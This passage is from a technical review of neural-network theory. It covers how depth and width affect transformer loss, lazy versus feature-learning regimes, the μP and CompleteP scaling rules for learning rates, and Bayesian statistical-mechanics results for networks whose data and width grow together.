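Fahim and Karim describe this as a U-shaped curve, but the loss falls again between 24 and 32 layers. The 32-layer model is only 0.006 worse than the 16-layer one, and each result comes from a single random seed. All the models used the same peak learning rate of 0.0003. When the width is fixed, every added layer contributes to the change in the output at each training step, so a deeper network usually needs a lower rate. The particle-physics study used a scheme meant to make the best rate independent of depth, and found that it still fell as one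 over the square root of depth. An unsuitable rate could easily produce differences as small as those in the table.

The gaps were larger in bigger models, where Fahim and Karim made the networks narrower as they made them deeper. At one billion weights, the loss was 0.16 higher with 80 layers than with 24. At three billion, it was 0.16 higher with 72 layers than with 40. At seven billion, it was 0.12 higher with 64 layers than with 32, though the 64-layer network had 7% fewer weights. Random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but the learning rate could explain part of them.

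The cause they propose resembles the one in the finite-width theory, but the numbers differ. They measured how far gradients travel back from the output before they fade, and found that this distance grows as about n^0.44. For a plain tanh network on the infinite-width critical line, Caesar's formula gives a distance of n/1.68. The transformers also had residual connections and normalization, which the formula does not cover. A depth penalty in these models therefore does not confirm that L/n is the controlling quantity.

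The warning about existing models has even weaker support. Fahim and Karim calculate that GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, is about four times too deep. They use a logarithmic formula for the critical depth, 2.43 ln n, which gives 23 layers. The power law n^0.44, starting from the same 15 layers at width 512, would give about 62. The logarithmic formula also fails for their own three-billion-weight models, giving about 19 layers at the width of the best one, which had 40.

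### What happens when the rate suits the shape

The particle-physics study controlled the training settings much better. Its transformers identify the kind of particle that started a jet, a spray of particles in a collider. The researchers first measured how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the network and the amount of data, then used the fitted rule to set both for every shape, at sizes of about 10, 30, 50 and 100 million weights. At each size, the loss had a shallow minimum as a function of the width-to-depth ratio, so a moderate departure from the best shape raised the loss only slightly. This fits the 2020 finding.

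As the models grew, the best ratio of width to depth rose roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The number of weights in a transformer is roughly proportional to Ln², where L is the depth and n is the width, so taken literally this means that the best depth stays the same and only the width grows. The estimate of Roberts and Yaida implies that the best depth is proportional to the width. The jet experiment contradicts this, at least for this architecture and over a tenfold range of sizes.

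In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of shapes in language models. They trained models with about 400 million weights, ranging from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640, so L/n went from 0.013 to 0.11. They compared ten ways of normalizing signals and passing them between layers, and tried four learning rates for each. The best learning rate did not depend on the shape, perhaps because adding layers and narrowing them have opposite effects on it.

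Going from 16 layers to 32 increased L/n by the same amount in three designs, but raised the loss in only one. In the standard design, with ordinary residual connections, the loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782. It fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, which keep several running sums of the layers' outputs and mix them, and from 2.751 to 2.718 with attention residuals, which give each layer its own weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. Both of these designs kept improving up to 70 layers.

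To find the reason, Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of layers outside the first quarter of trained 32-layer models and measured the loss again. In the standard design, only about 8% of the swaps changed the loss by more than 15%, compared with 35% for hyper-connections and 46% for attention residuals. Late layers in the standard design are thus largely interchangeable, and adding more of them gains little. This redundancy is a different problem from the one in Roberts and Yaida's theory, where excessive depth does harm because networks vary too much from one random draw to the next. Both problems make deep, narrow networks worse.

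For larger models, with 1.6 billion weights, Wang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. Attention residuals still improved with depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, repeated the protocol with a design in which each layer reads a compact memory of earlier outputs. This design did best at moderate shapes with 400 million weights, but at 1.6 billion its results improved steadily with depth. The best shape therefore became deeper as the model grew, the opposite of the jet experiment. González-Martínez and colleagues took their learning rates from DepthBench without retuning them, so this reversal needs checking.

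Comparing only two shapes cannot locate an optimum. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that a 36-layer language model with about a billion weights beat a 9-layer one of the same size. Fahim and Karim found that 24 layers beat 80 at a similar size. The two results are compatible, since the best depth could lie between 9 and 80 layers.

The plain-network theory also covers layers of unequal width. Each layer of width n adds a fluctuation proportional to 1/n, so L/n becomes the sum of 1/n over the layers. For a given number of layers and weights, that sum is smallest when all layers are equally wide. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compared five shapes at about 500 million weights, and the best was wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. This shape consistently did better than the usual constant width, so its advantage doesn't come from a smaller build-up of the fluctuations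 that the theory describes.

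## Infinite width with feature learning, and rules for scaling up

A theory of very wide networks can predict how the best learning rate changes with a network's shape, provided that the hidden layers in the theory still learn features. They don't learn features in the limit that gives the neural tangent kernel. This is because the output is multiplied by 1/√n, where n is the width, and not because the width is infinite.

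### One network at different output scales

Consider a network with n hidden neurons, no activation function and a single input that always equals 1:

f = (α/n)(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ)

The weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the right answer is 1. Setting α = √n gives the multiplier 1/√n of the kernel calculation, while α = 1 gives 1/n. With a learning rate of n/α², the output learns equally fast at first for every α, and gradient descent moves the weights at the rates

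daⱼ/dt = (1 − f)wⱼ/α

dwⱼ/dt = (1 − f)aⱼ/α

Let K be the average of aⱼ² + wⱼ² over the neurons. The output then changes at the rate (1 − f)K, so K is the tangent kernel, multiplied by the learning rate. K itself changes at the rate 4f(1 − f)/α². In a wide network K starts at 2 and f at about zero, and dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives

K = 2√(1 + f²/α²)

The table shows the state of the network when the output reaches 1.

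| α | K after training | Typical change in a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2.001 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 2.0001 | 0.005 |

For a fixed α these numbers do not depend on the width. With the multiplier 1/n, the weights therefore change by about half their initial size even in an infinitely wide network, which is the rich regime. With the multiplier 1/√n, α grows with width, reaching 100 for ten thousand neurons, and the network becomes lazy. Its output then starts at a random value instead of zero, which changes K only slightly. With a multiplier smaller than 1/n, the weights would move further as the width grows, so 1/n is the boundary case.

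Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training is not specific to wide networks. Almost any model whose initial output is zero becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large enough constant α. A tiny movement of the weights then fits the data, so the gradients barely change. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearization shrinks as 1/α. In the example above, the change from lazy to rich is gradual. Huang and Deng note that whether the transition is sharp depends on the model.

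Chizat and colleagues tested the effect on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which learned from a teacher with three neurons. They varied the size of the initial weights, which has the same effect as a multiplier because doubling every weight in such a network quadruples its output. With two-dimensional inputs, the neurons lined up with the teacher's only when the initial weights were small, as in the teacher-student experiment of the first section. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the value for the linearized network. They also varied the width. Wider networks generalized poorly with the multiplier 1/√n, but the test loss stayed near zero with 1/n.

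They then trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, both several times wider than usual. The networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy with standard training, but only 61.7% and 56.7% with the output multiplied by ten million. The gap overstates the disadvantage of a fixed kernel, because the lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% on their training images. Their kernels had such unequal eigenvalues that training could not finish in a reasonable time. Linear methods with well-chosen fixed features had reached 82% to 84%, which is still below the ordinary networks.

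### Deriving the maximal update parametrization

In deeper networks, each layer needs its own scaling rule. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every set of rules that scales initial weights, multipliers and learning rates as powers of the width. They looked for a set that lets every layer learn while signals and outputs stay finite.

The answer follows from the way a sum of n terms grows. If the terms have independent random signs, the sum grows as √n. If they tend to have the same sign, it grows as n. A hidden neuron's initial weights are independent of the signals sⱼ that arrive from the layer below, so weights of size 1/√n give a weighted sum of size 1. A training step is different, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it carries:

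Δwᵢⱼ = cᵢsⱼ

Δzᵢ = Δwᵢ₁s₁ + … + Δwᵢₙsₙ = cᵢ(s₁² + … + sₙ²)

All the terms in the last bracket are positive, so each hidden weight must change by about 1/n per step to change the weighted sum by a fixed amount, although its initial size is 1/√n.

The first hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its initial weights and their changes should both be of size 1. The output weights must change by about 1/n per step, for the same reason as the hidden weights. They must also start at size 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, which corresponds to the multiplier 1/n in the example. This is because training moves each neuron in the last hidden layer in a direction set by its output weight, so the effects of these movements add up in the output. With output weights of size 1/√n, hidden changes of size 1 would change the output by about √n.

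These requirements translate into settings for Adam, the optimizer family commonly used to train language models. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate in each step. The table gives the factors by which to multiply each setting when going from a tuned small network to one m times as wide, in the form that *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses for transformers.

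| Weights | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Multiplier on the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1 | 1 | 1/m |

In the last row, the multiplier has the same effect as dividing both the initial weights and their changes by m. Going from width 256 to 2,048, for instance, means dividing the learning rate of the hidden weights by eight and keeping the others, including those for biases, the same. The weight decay of the hidden weights is multiplied by m, and the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero is divided by m. Transformers also need a change in how they compare positions in a text, which they do by multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding the products. Training correlates the two lists, so the sum has to be divided by the number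 of terms instead of the square root of that number.

Plain gradient descent needs different learning rates because the gradients depend on width. They are of order 1 for the output weights and 1/n for all the others. The learning rate must therefore grow as n for the first layer, stay constant for the hidden layers and shrink as 1/n for the output layer.

This is the maximal update parametrization, often written μP. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that it is maximal because a larger multiplier on any layer would make the signals or their changes grow without bound as the width increases. With standard initialization, the output weights are of size 1/√n, and the largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent falls as 1/n. At that rate the hidden responses change by only 1/√n, so the infinite-width limit is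 lazy. Yang and Hu checked the learning rates with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable rate fell as 1/n with standard initialization but stayed constant under μP.

They also proved that every rule in their family that keeps the network stable and lets its output change gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit, but not both. The proof covers multilayer perceptrons with tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, trained for a fixed number of steps. In any limit with feature learning, the output starts at exactly zero and training follows the same course for every random draw of the initial weights, so a Gaussian process over initial functions no longer describes the network. In the kernel limit, training on one task leaves the hidden layers no more useful for a second task than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the success of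 pretrained models.

Yang and Hu calculated the feature-learning limit exactly for two tasks that depend on learned representations. One was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The other was recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. In both, the infinitely wide feature-learning network outperformed the kernel limit, and finite networks did worse than the infinite one but approached its performance as their width grew. The word representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but with feature learning the cities separated from the states.

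### Following the kernels as they change

A network in the rich regime has no fixed kernel, so the formula for the test error of kernel regression no longer applies. Dynamical mean-field theory takes its place. In the example at the start of this section, two averages, f and K, determined the whole course of training. With an activation function φ, no short list of averages is enough, but neurons in a single hidden layer still influence one another only through the network's output. With the multiplier 1/n and a learning rate of n, the output weight of neuron j changes at the rate

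daⱼ/dt = (1/P) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) φ(wⱼ·x_μ)

and its incoming weights obey a similar equation. The errors y_μ − f(x_μ) contain an average over all the neurons, which is not random at infinite width. Each neuron therefore moves independently of the others, under error curves that are the same for all.

These error curves depend in turn on the neurons. One way to solve for both is to guess the curves for the whole of training, simulate a large sample of single neurons under them, and average the results to get the network's output. The output gives new error curves, which replace the guess, and the process repeats until the new curves match the previous ones.

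In 2022 Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived such equations for networks of any fixed depth. The equations use two kernels for each layer. The first, Φ, is the average product of a neuron's responses to two inputs at two moments in training. The second, G, is the same average for the gradients that travel back from the output. Adding up the products of Φ and G over the layers gives the tangent kernel at any moment.

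In deep networks, every forward and backward pass uses the same initial random matrices, so a neuron's earlier activity can affect its later activity through the other layers. Its weighted sum has three parts: a random Gaussian part whose covariance is set by Φ in the layer below, a part learned from the data, and a part that depends on the neuron's own earlier activity. All three depend on the kernels, and averages over neurons determine the kernels in turn. If the output multiplier is large, the kernels stop changing and the results for lazy training apply again.

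Solving the equations often takes more computation than training a wide network. With 100 examples and 100 training steps, there are 10,000 combinations of example and time, so each kernel has 100 million entries, one for each pair of combinations. The equations are therefore most useful for small problems, simplified data and working out how the settings should scale. Still, they show that feature learning has a well-defined infinite-width limit that one can calculate without training a network.

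### Two ways to take the depth to infinity

The maximal update parametrization was derived for a fixed depth. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running signal. If L blocks make random, independent contributions, their sum grows as √L. Multiplying each contribution by 1/√L prevents this growth. In a linear network with critical weights, the squared signal then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/L per block, so its total growth over all L blocks is at most a factor of e (about 2.72) at any depth.

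A multiplier of 1/L also keeps the signal stable, but the blocks' initial random contributions then add up to only about 1/√L and disappear in very deep networks. The blocks still matter because the changes they learn can all point in the same direction. Simon and colleagues describe the two resulting limits. With 1/√L, the signal changes randomly from block to block, following a stochastic differential equation with depth in place of time, while with 1/L it changes smoothly, as in an ordinary differential equation.

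In both cases, each block should contribute about 1/L to the change in the signal per training step, so that L blocks together change it by a fixed amount. With the multiplier 1/L, the weights can move equally far at any depth, so Adam's learning rate stays the same. With 1/√L, the weights must move less in deeper networks, so the learning rate must fall as 1/√L.

Dey and colleagues showed that this difference affects what a block can learn. Take a block with two weights u and v that adds uvh to the signal h, times the multiplier. If a training step changes the weights by δᵤ and δᵥ, the block's contribution changes by

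multiplier × (uδᵥ + vδᵤ + δᵤδᵥ)h

A linearized block would miss the last term. Suppose u = v = 1. With the multiplier 1/L and changes of 0.1, this term is 5% as large as the other two together at every depth. With 1/√L, the changes must be 0.1/√L, so in a network of 100 blocks the term is only 0.5% as large. Each block therefore becomes lazy as depth grows, even though the signal through the whole network still changes. In simulations of this small model, the block approached its linearized version as predicted, at a rate of 1/√L. Only 1/L avoids this laziness, and Dey and colleagues call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

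They compared the rules on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. When all the models were trained on the same amount of text, only the 1/L rule kept the best learning rate and the best initial variance the same at every depth, so settings tuned on two layers also worked for 128. They then trained models of various shapes with about 1.5 billion weights, not counting the weights that convert words to numbers and back. Each model was trained on 20 words or word fragments per weight. The table shows the loss on new text.

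| Shape | Width rules only | Blocks scaled by 1/√L | Blocks scaled by 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers of width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers of width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

Compared with the width rules alone, the 1/L rule saved 11.8% of the computation for the first shape and 34.4% for the second. The results also bear on experiments about the best transformer shape. Going from 32 to 179 layers raised the loss by 0.084 without a depth rule and by 0.044 with the 1/L rule, so about half of the apparent penalty for depth came from poor scaling. With the 1/L rule, a width only 12 times the depth was enough to stay within 1% of the best loss, compared with 39 times under the width rules alone. The best ratio of width to depth rose with model size, as in the jet experiment.

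The results contradict a 2023 study by Greg Yang and colleagues, who preferred 1/√L because it lets different layers learn more varied features. They also argued that no multiplier would make the best settings transfer exactly across depths. The new experiments favour 1/L for transformers of this kind, but the lazy-block explanation is plausible rather than proven. The theory also assumes a fixed amount of training data, while the larger experiments trained bigger models on more data. Simon and colleagues think it is still unclear which of the two limits matters more.

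Other conditions lead to other depth rules. In *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied convolutional and residual networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They required the mean squared change in the weighted sums during one training step, averaged over the whole network, to equal 1. The learning rate must then fall with depth L as L^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs a learning rate eight times lower. Earlier work had found the same exponent for multilayer perceptrons, and the learning rates measured in their experiments followed it closely. A learning rate that transfers across widths can therefore still be wrong at a new depth.

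### When width and depth both grow

In plain networks, the limit depends on the ratio of depth to width as both grow. Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang showed in 2023 that the limit does not depend on this ratio in residual networks with the multiplier 1/√L, at least before training. Training makes the question harder because it correlates the weights of different layers.

In October 2026 Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extended the result to training. They proved that a linear residual network's output after any fixed number of steps approaches the same value however width and depth go to infinity. The typical error is at most

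C(n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2))

where C depends on the number of steps but not on width or depth. The proof requires gradient clipping, a common technique that limits the size of each training step. Without clipping, the outputs of nearly all networks still converge, but the mean squared output becomes infinite after a single step as depth grows. The cause is a few extremely unlikely random draws with enormous outputs.

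Zhang and Hayou measured the errors on an artificial regression task with 128 examples. The width error fell at close to the proved rate of n^(−1/2), while the depth error fell faster, at about 1/L after the first few steps. Doubling the depth therefore halves the depth error, whereas the width must quadruple to halve the width error. In further experiments with five fixed ratios of depth to width, from 0.05 to 2, the outputs approached a common value for all five ratios, both on the regression task and in classifying simulated particle collisions.

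A ratio of 2 would cause very large fluctuations in a plain network, but in these residual networks L/n no longer determines the outcome once L and n are both large. So far the theorem covers only networks without activation functions. Zhang and Hayou found the same convergence with five activation functions, but in networks of modest size trained for only ten steps. Louis-Pierre Chaintron and colleagues had proved a corresponding result for the multiplier 1/L earlier in 2026.

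### Learning rates that carry over from small models

The scaling rules became widely known as a way to tune large models. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the width grew under the standard parametrization but stayed nearly constant under the maximal update parametrization, so an engineer could tune a small model and use its settings for a large one. Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million weights and applied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took about 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

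This prediction concerned networks of practical size, but the test covered only a few numbers. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues ran a stronger test by checking whether networks of different widths learn the same function under the feature-learning scaling. On CIFAR-5m, wide enough networks had the same loss throughout training and made nearly the same predictions on individual test images. Their internal representations also agreed. On ImageNet and in language modelling, the agreement held early in training, but the differences between widths grew later.

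Vyas and colleagues found two causes for these differences. Narrow networks vary more from one random draw to the next, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variation. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also deviate systematically from the infinite-width result.

Although finite networks differ noticeably from the limit, their best learning rates agree well, partly because a small error in the learning rate raises the loss only slightly. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola as a function of the logarithm of the rate, so halving the error on that scale cuts the excess loss to a quarter. Simon and colleagues also point to evidence that a few properties of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. In 2024 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that one of these is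 the largest curvature of the loss, which limits the usable learning rate. Nikhil Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2025 that one part of the improvement during training hardly depends on width and sets the best learning rate, while the rest depends on width but barely shifts the best rate. In the same year Hayou proved for linear multilayer perceptrons that, as width grows, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant under the maximal update parametrization but not under standard scaling.

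Weight decay complicates this picture. In AdamW, a common version of Adam, each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. If the updates have size η and are roughly independent, the mean squared weight w² changes in each step by about

η² − 2ηλw²

The squared weight size settles where its net change is zero, at w² = η/(2λ). Each update then changes the weights by a fraction η/w = √(2ηλ), whatever their initial size. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 1.4% per step. The scaling table divides η by m and multiplies λ by m, so this fraction is eventually the same at every width.

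Early in training, relative changes to the hidden weights are smaller in wider networks, because weights of size 1/√n change by 1/n, which is a fraction 1/√n of their size. The derivation of the learning-rate rule requires this because it assumes that the updates line up with the incoming signals and the weights do not. In 2025 Atli Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the changes in the hidden responses similar across widths. They concluded that the rule acts mainly as a longer warm-up, a period of small steps at the start, and found that a modified warm-up schedule could largely replace it.

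This weakens learning-rate transfer as evidence for the infinite-width limit, because transfer in long training runs with weight decay may have a different cause. It does not undermine the mathematics of the limit, which describes a fixed number of steps. Dey and colleagues found that models trained on more text per weight, with tuned weight decay and batch size, were much less sensitive to the learning rate, so the gains from any scaling rule may look smaller for such models.

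### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Computers solve the equations of fluid flow by dividing space and time into small steps. Finer steps take more computation but bring the answer closer to the exact one. Simon and colleagues suggest that width and depth work the same way, and call this the Discretization Hypothesis. A real network would then be a rough approximation of an infinite one, and its finite size would save computation, data or memory but usually make its predictions worse.

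Roberts and Yaida, by contrast, treat finite width as the source of feature learning. These views are mathematically compatible because they start from different output scales. With an output multiplier of 1/√n, feature learning disappears as the width n grows, and the 1/n expansion describes what remains at finite width. With a multiplier of 1/n, feature learning survives in the infinite-width limit, so finite width is not necessary for it.

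The views disagree about whether finite size can be useful in itself. Roberts and Yaida's estimate of the best depth implies that it can be, but the experiments so far offer little support for this. Orthogonal weights, which suppress much of the finite-width fluctuation, improved deep plain networks. Vyas and colleagues found that wide networks beat averages of narrow ones. Finite convolutional networks have beaten an infinite one in some comparisons, but these are not evidence that finite size itself helps, because the infinite network was a kernel or Gaussian process that could not learn features.

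Simon and colleagues also say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained in any other way. An experimenter would have to scale a narrow and a wide network correctly, tune them separately, and show that the narrow one performs better on many tasks. They would also have to show that the gap remains after changes such as more weight decay, added noise or a shorter training run, because a wide network that loses on a small dataset might only need one of these.

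The hypothesis could be true but of limited use if real networks are far from the limit. The proofs keep the number of examples or training steps fixed as width grows, but GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments, about 24 million times its width. For such models, the growing differences that Vyas and colleagues saw on harder tasks may be the more relevant result, and a limit in which data and width grow together may be a better approximation.

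## Statistical mechanics of Bayesian networks when data and width grow together

The infinite-width limits discussed so far keep the number of training examples P fixed while the width n grows. In the proportional regime, P and n go to infinity together at a fixed ratio P/n. Gradient descent is hard to analyze in this limit, so much of the theory averages over the Bayesian posterior instead. The posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(−loss/T). As the temperature T approaches zero, only weights that fit the training data exactly keep any probability, and their relative probabilities come from the initial distribution.

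### How to sample the posterior

To test such calculations, researchers need networks drawn from the posterior. Langevin dynamics produces them by adding noise to gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η × gradient + √(2ηT) × ε

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for every weight at every step. The gradient includes a weight-decay term that represents the initial distribution. For a single weight w with total loss ½aw², each step adds 2ηT to the variance of w, while the gradient removes a fraction of about 2ηa of that variance. The two balance at a variance of T/a. The posterior formula gives a Gaussian proportional to exp(−½aw²/T), which has the same variance, so the weight ends up with the posterior distribution.

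Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and the loss as its potential energy. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a while, and then accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for numerical errors. Successive samples are farther apart than in Langevin dynamics.

Both methods are slow. In the experiments reported in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022), Langevin dynamics took between 100,000 and a million steps to settle, even though the training sets had at most a few thousand images.

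### One number that rescales the kernel

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved deep linear networks by eliminating the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. They found that in the proportional regime the infinite-width kernel K keeps its form but is multiplied by a number that depends on the data, an adjustment physicists call renormalization. The result is exact in the limit and holds for any training inputs and answers, as long as there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

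For one hidden layer, a shorter calculation gives the same answer. Write the network as

f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁h₁(x) + … + aₙhₙ(x))

where the output weights aⱼ start as standard Gaussian numbers and the hidden responses hⱼ are independent Gaussian processes with kernel K. If we hold the output weights fixed, f is a sum of independent Gaussian processes, so it is itself a Gaussian process. Its kernel is uK, with

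u = (a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n

The network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes that differ only in their scale u. Before training, the probability of u is proportional, for large n, to exp[(n/2)(ln u − u)], which has its peak at u = 1. Given u, the probability of the training answers y is proportional to exp[−(P/2)(ln u + r/u)], where

r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P

If P stays fixed while n grows, the first expression dominates and u = 1, which is the Gaussian process limit. If P grows in proportion to n, both exponents are of the same order. Multiplying the two expressions and setting the derivative of the total exponent to zero gives the most probable scale:

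1 − u = (P/n)(1 − r/u)

This is Li and Sompolinsky's self-consistency equation for one hidden layer with critical weights. Here r measures how the answers compare with the typical output of an infinitely wide random network. It averages 1 for answers drawn from that network's Gaussian process, and it is larger if the answers are bigger or follow patterns that are unlikely under the kernel. If P/n = 1/2 and r = 3, the equation becomes u² − u/2 − 3/2 = 0. Its only positive solution is u = 1.5, so the kernel is 1.5 times as large as at infinite width.

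| P/n | u for r = 3 | u for r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.36 |

As the amount of data grows, u moves from its initial value of 1 towards r, the scale that suits the answers.

The effect on predictions is smaller than one might expect. At zero temperature the average prediction is k*ᵀK⁻¹y, the kernel regression formula without noise, and a factor that multiplies both k* and K cancels. The average over the posterior is therefore the same at every width. Only the variance between sampled networks changes, by the factor u, so the expected error of one sampled network at a new input is

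(average prediction − true answer)² + u × (variance at infinite width)

Narrow networks do worse than wide ones if r is above 1 and better if it is below 1. In Li and Sompolinsky's simulations with noisy linear teachers, the error rose with width in one setting and fell in the other, as predicted. At higher temperatures the factor no longer cancels, and u changes the average prediction too.

With L hidden layers, the kernel is multiplied by u^L, which also replaces u in the last term of the equation. At infinite width, weights of variance σ_w²/n multiply the kernel of a linear network by σ_w² in every layer, so in a very deep network the kernel vanishes or explodes unless σ_w² = 1. In the proportional regime, u^L stays finite at any depth as long as σ_w²(1 − P/n) is below 1. With half as many examples as neurons per layer, this holds for any σ_w² below 2. Weights that make the signal vanish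 or explode don't fit the training labels, so they have little posterior probability.

### Depth, data and width in one ratio

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) solved the zero-temperature problem exactly for networks with a single output, at any depth L, width n and number of examples P. The formulas use Meijer G-functions, special functions that are hard to interpret directly. But when P and L are both large and both much smaller than n, and the weights are critical, the results depend on P, L and n only through LP/n.

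The earlier result on fluctuations helps to explain why. In a random linear network, the logarithm of the signal size has a variance of about 2L/n. The P training answers, taken alone, would determine the logarithm of the scale with a variance of 2/P. The ratio of these variances is LP/n, so this number measures how far the data can move the scale from its initial value. Balancing the two gives an equation for the kernel's total factor U:

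ln U = (LP/n)(r/U − 1)

This is equivalent to Hanin and Zlokapa's formula. For r = 3, U is 1.17 at LP/n = 0.1, 1.85 at 1, 2.73 at 10 and 2.97 at 100. A network with 10 layers of width 10,000 and 1,000 examples has LP/n = 1, and so does one with 100 layers of that width and 100 examples. Doubling the depth increases LP/n as much as doubling the data does.

Hanin and Zlokapa offer another interpretation of LP/n. A product of L random matrices of width n shrinks all but about n/L directions to almost nothing, so LP/n is roughly the number of examples, P, per usable direction.

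They also calculated the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the training answers before it has fitted them. Bayesian statisticians use it to choose between models. With critical weights, the evidence always increases with LP/n, and if P is proportional to n, it is highest at a depth proportional to the width. Hanin and Zlokapa regard this as perhaps the first principled Bayesian reason to prefer deep networks. In Roberts and Yaida's finite-width theory, a large spread between random networks makes a deep network unusable, but here the spread is useful because the posterior can give more weight to networks whose scale suits the data.

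But a linear network gains very little from this. Its average prediction is the smallest-norm fit at every depth, and the data adjust only the size of the prediction's random part, in directions that the training inputs do not cover. A shallow network reaches the same posterior if its initial weight variance is chosen to suit the data, a choice that depth makes unnecessary.

### Nonlinear networks with one hidden layer

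With a nonlinear activation function, the calculation involves sums of a neuron's responses to all P examples, each multiplied by a coefficient. The responses are correlated because the same weights produce all of them, so the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply. Pacelli and colleagues used an extension, the Breuer–Major theorem, under which such sums still become Gaussian if the correlations between inputs are weak enough. The rest of the calculation is almost unchanged from the linear case. For activation functions whose average response is zero, it leads to the same equation for u, with the nonlinear network's Gaussian-process kernel in place of the linear one.

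Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact in the limit, but for common activation functions the theorem's conditions guarantee this only up to a number of examples that grows as the square root of the input dimension. For 784-pixel images, that is a few dozen examples, while the experiments used hundreds or thousands. Pacelli and colleagues believe the condition is too strict, since the formula also holds well beyond it for linear and quadratic activation functions.

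The tests of these predictions used two tasks, distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 and distinguishing cars from planes in grayscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks had one hidden layer with an S-shaped activation function. Measured test errors followed the predicted curves as the width changed, rising or falling according to whether r was below or above 1. With the best settings, the networks correctly classified 99.9% of the digits and 86% of the vehicles.

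A second set of experiments explains why narrow networks did better in some cases. The theory predicts that reducing the initial variance of the output weights lowers the error at every width and eventually makes it independent of width, and the experiments confirmed both predictions. The advantage of narrow networks therefore comes from scale, which the programmer can also adjust directly, and not from finite size itself, so it does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis of the previous section.

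### How the hidden layers change

A single factor u seems to leave no room for feature learning, but it describes only the output. Li and Sompolinsky also calculated the average similarity between the hidden responses to two training examples. For one hidden layer with critical weights it is, up to a term that is negligible for large n,

K(x_μ, x_ν) + y_μy_ν/(nu)

With 1,000 examples whose answers are 1 or −1, a width of 2,000 and r = 3, u is 1.5. Training raises the similarity of two examples by 1/3,000 if their answers match and lowers it by the same amount if they differ. If the pattern of answers is an eigenvector of the kernel, its eigenvalue before training is 1/r, or 0.33. Each change in similarity is tiny, but because all the changes follow this pattern, together they add 1,000/3,000 to the eigenvalue, which doubles it.

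Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, built a theory around this kernel adaptation. They argued that finite width affects the posterior in several ways but that the changes in the kernels matter most. The weighted sums stay nearly Gaussian, and different neurons in a layer stay nearly independent. At infinite width, each layer's kernel depends only on the layer below. In their equations it also depends on the layers above, which pass back information about the training errors, so one has to solve for all the kernels together. The kernel grows in the direction of the remaining errors, which makes them easier to fit.

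The strength of the effect depends on the feature-learning scale,

(1/n) δᵀQδ

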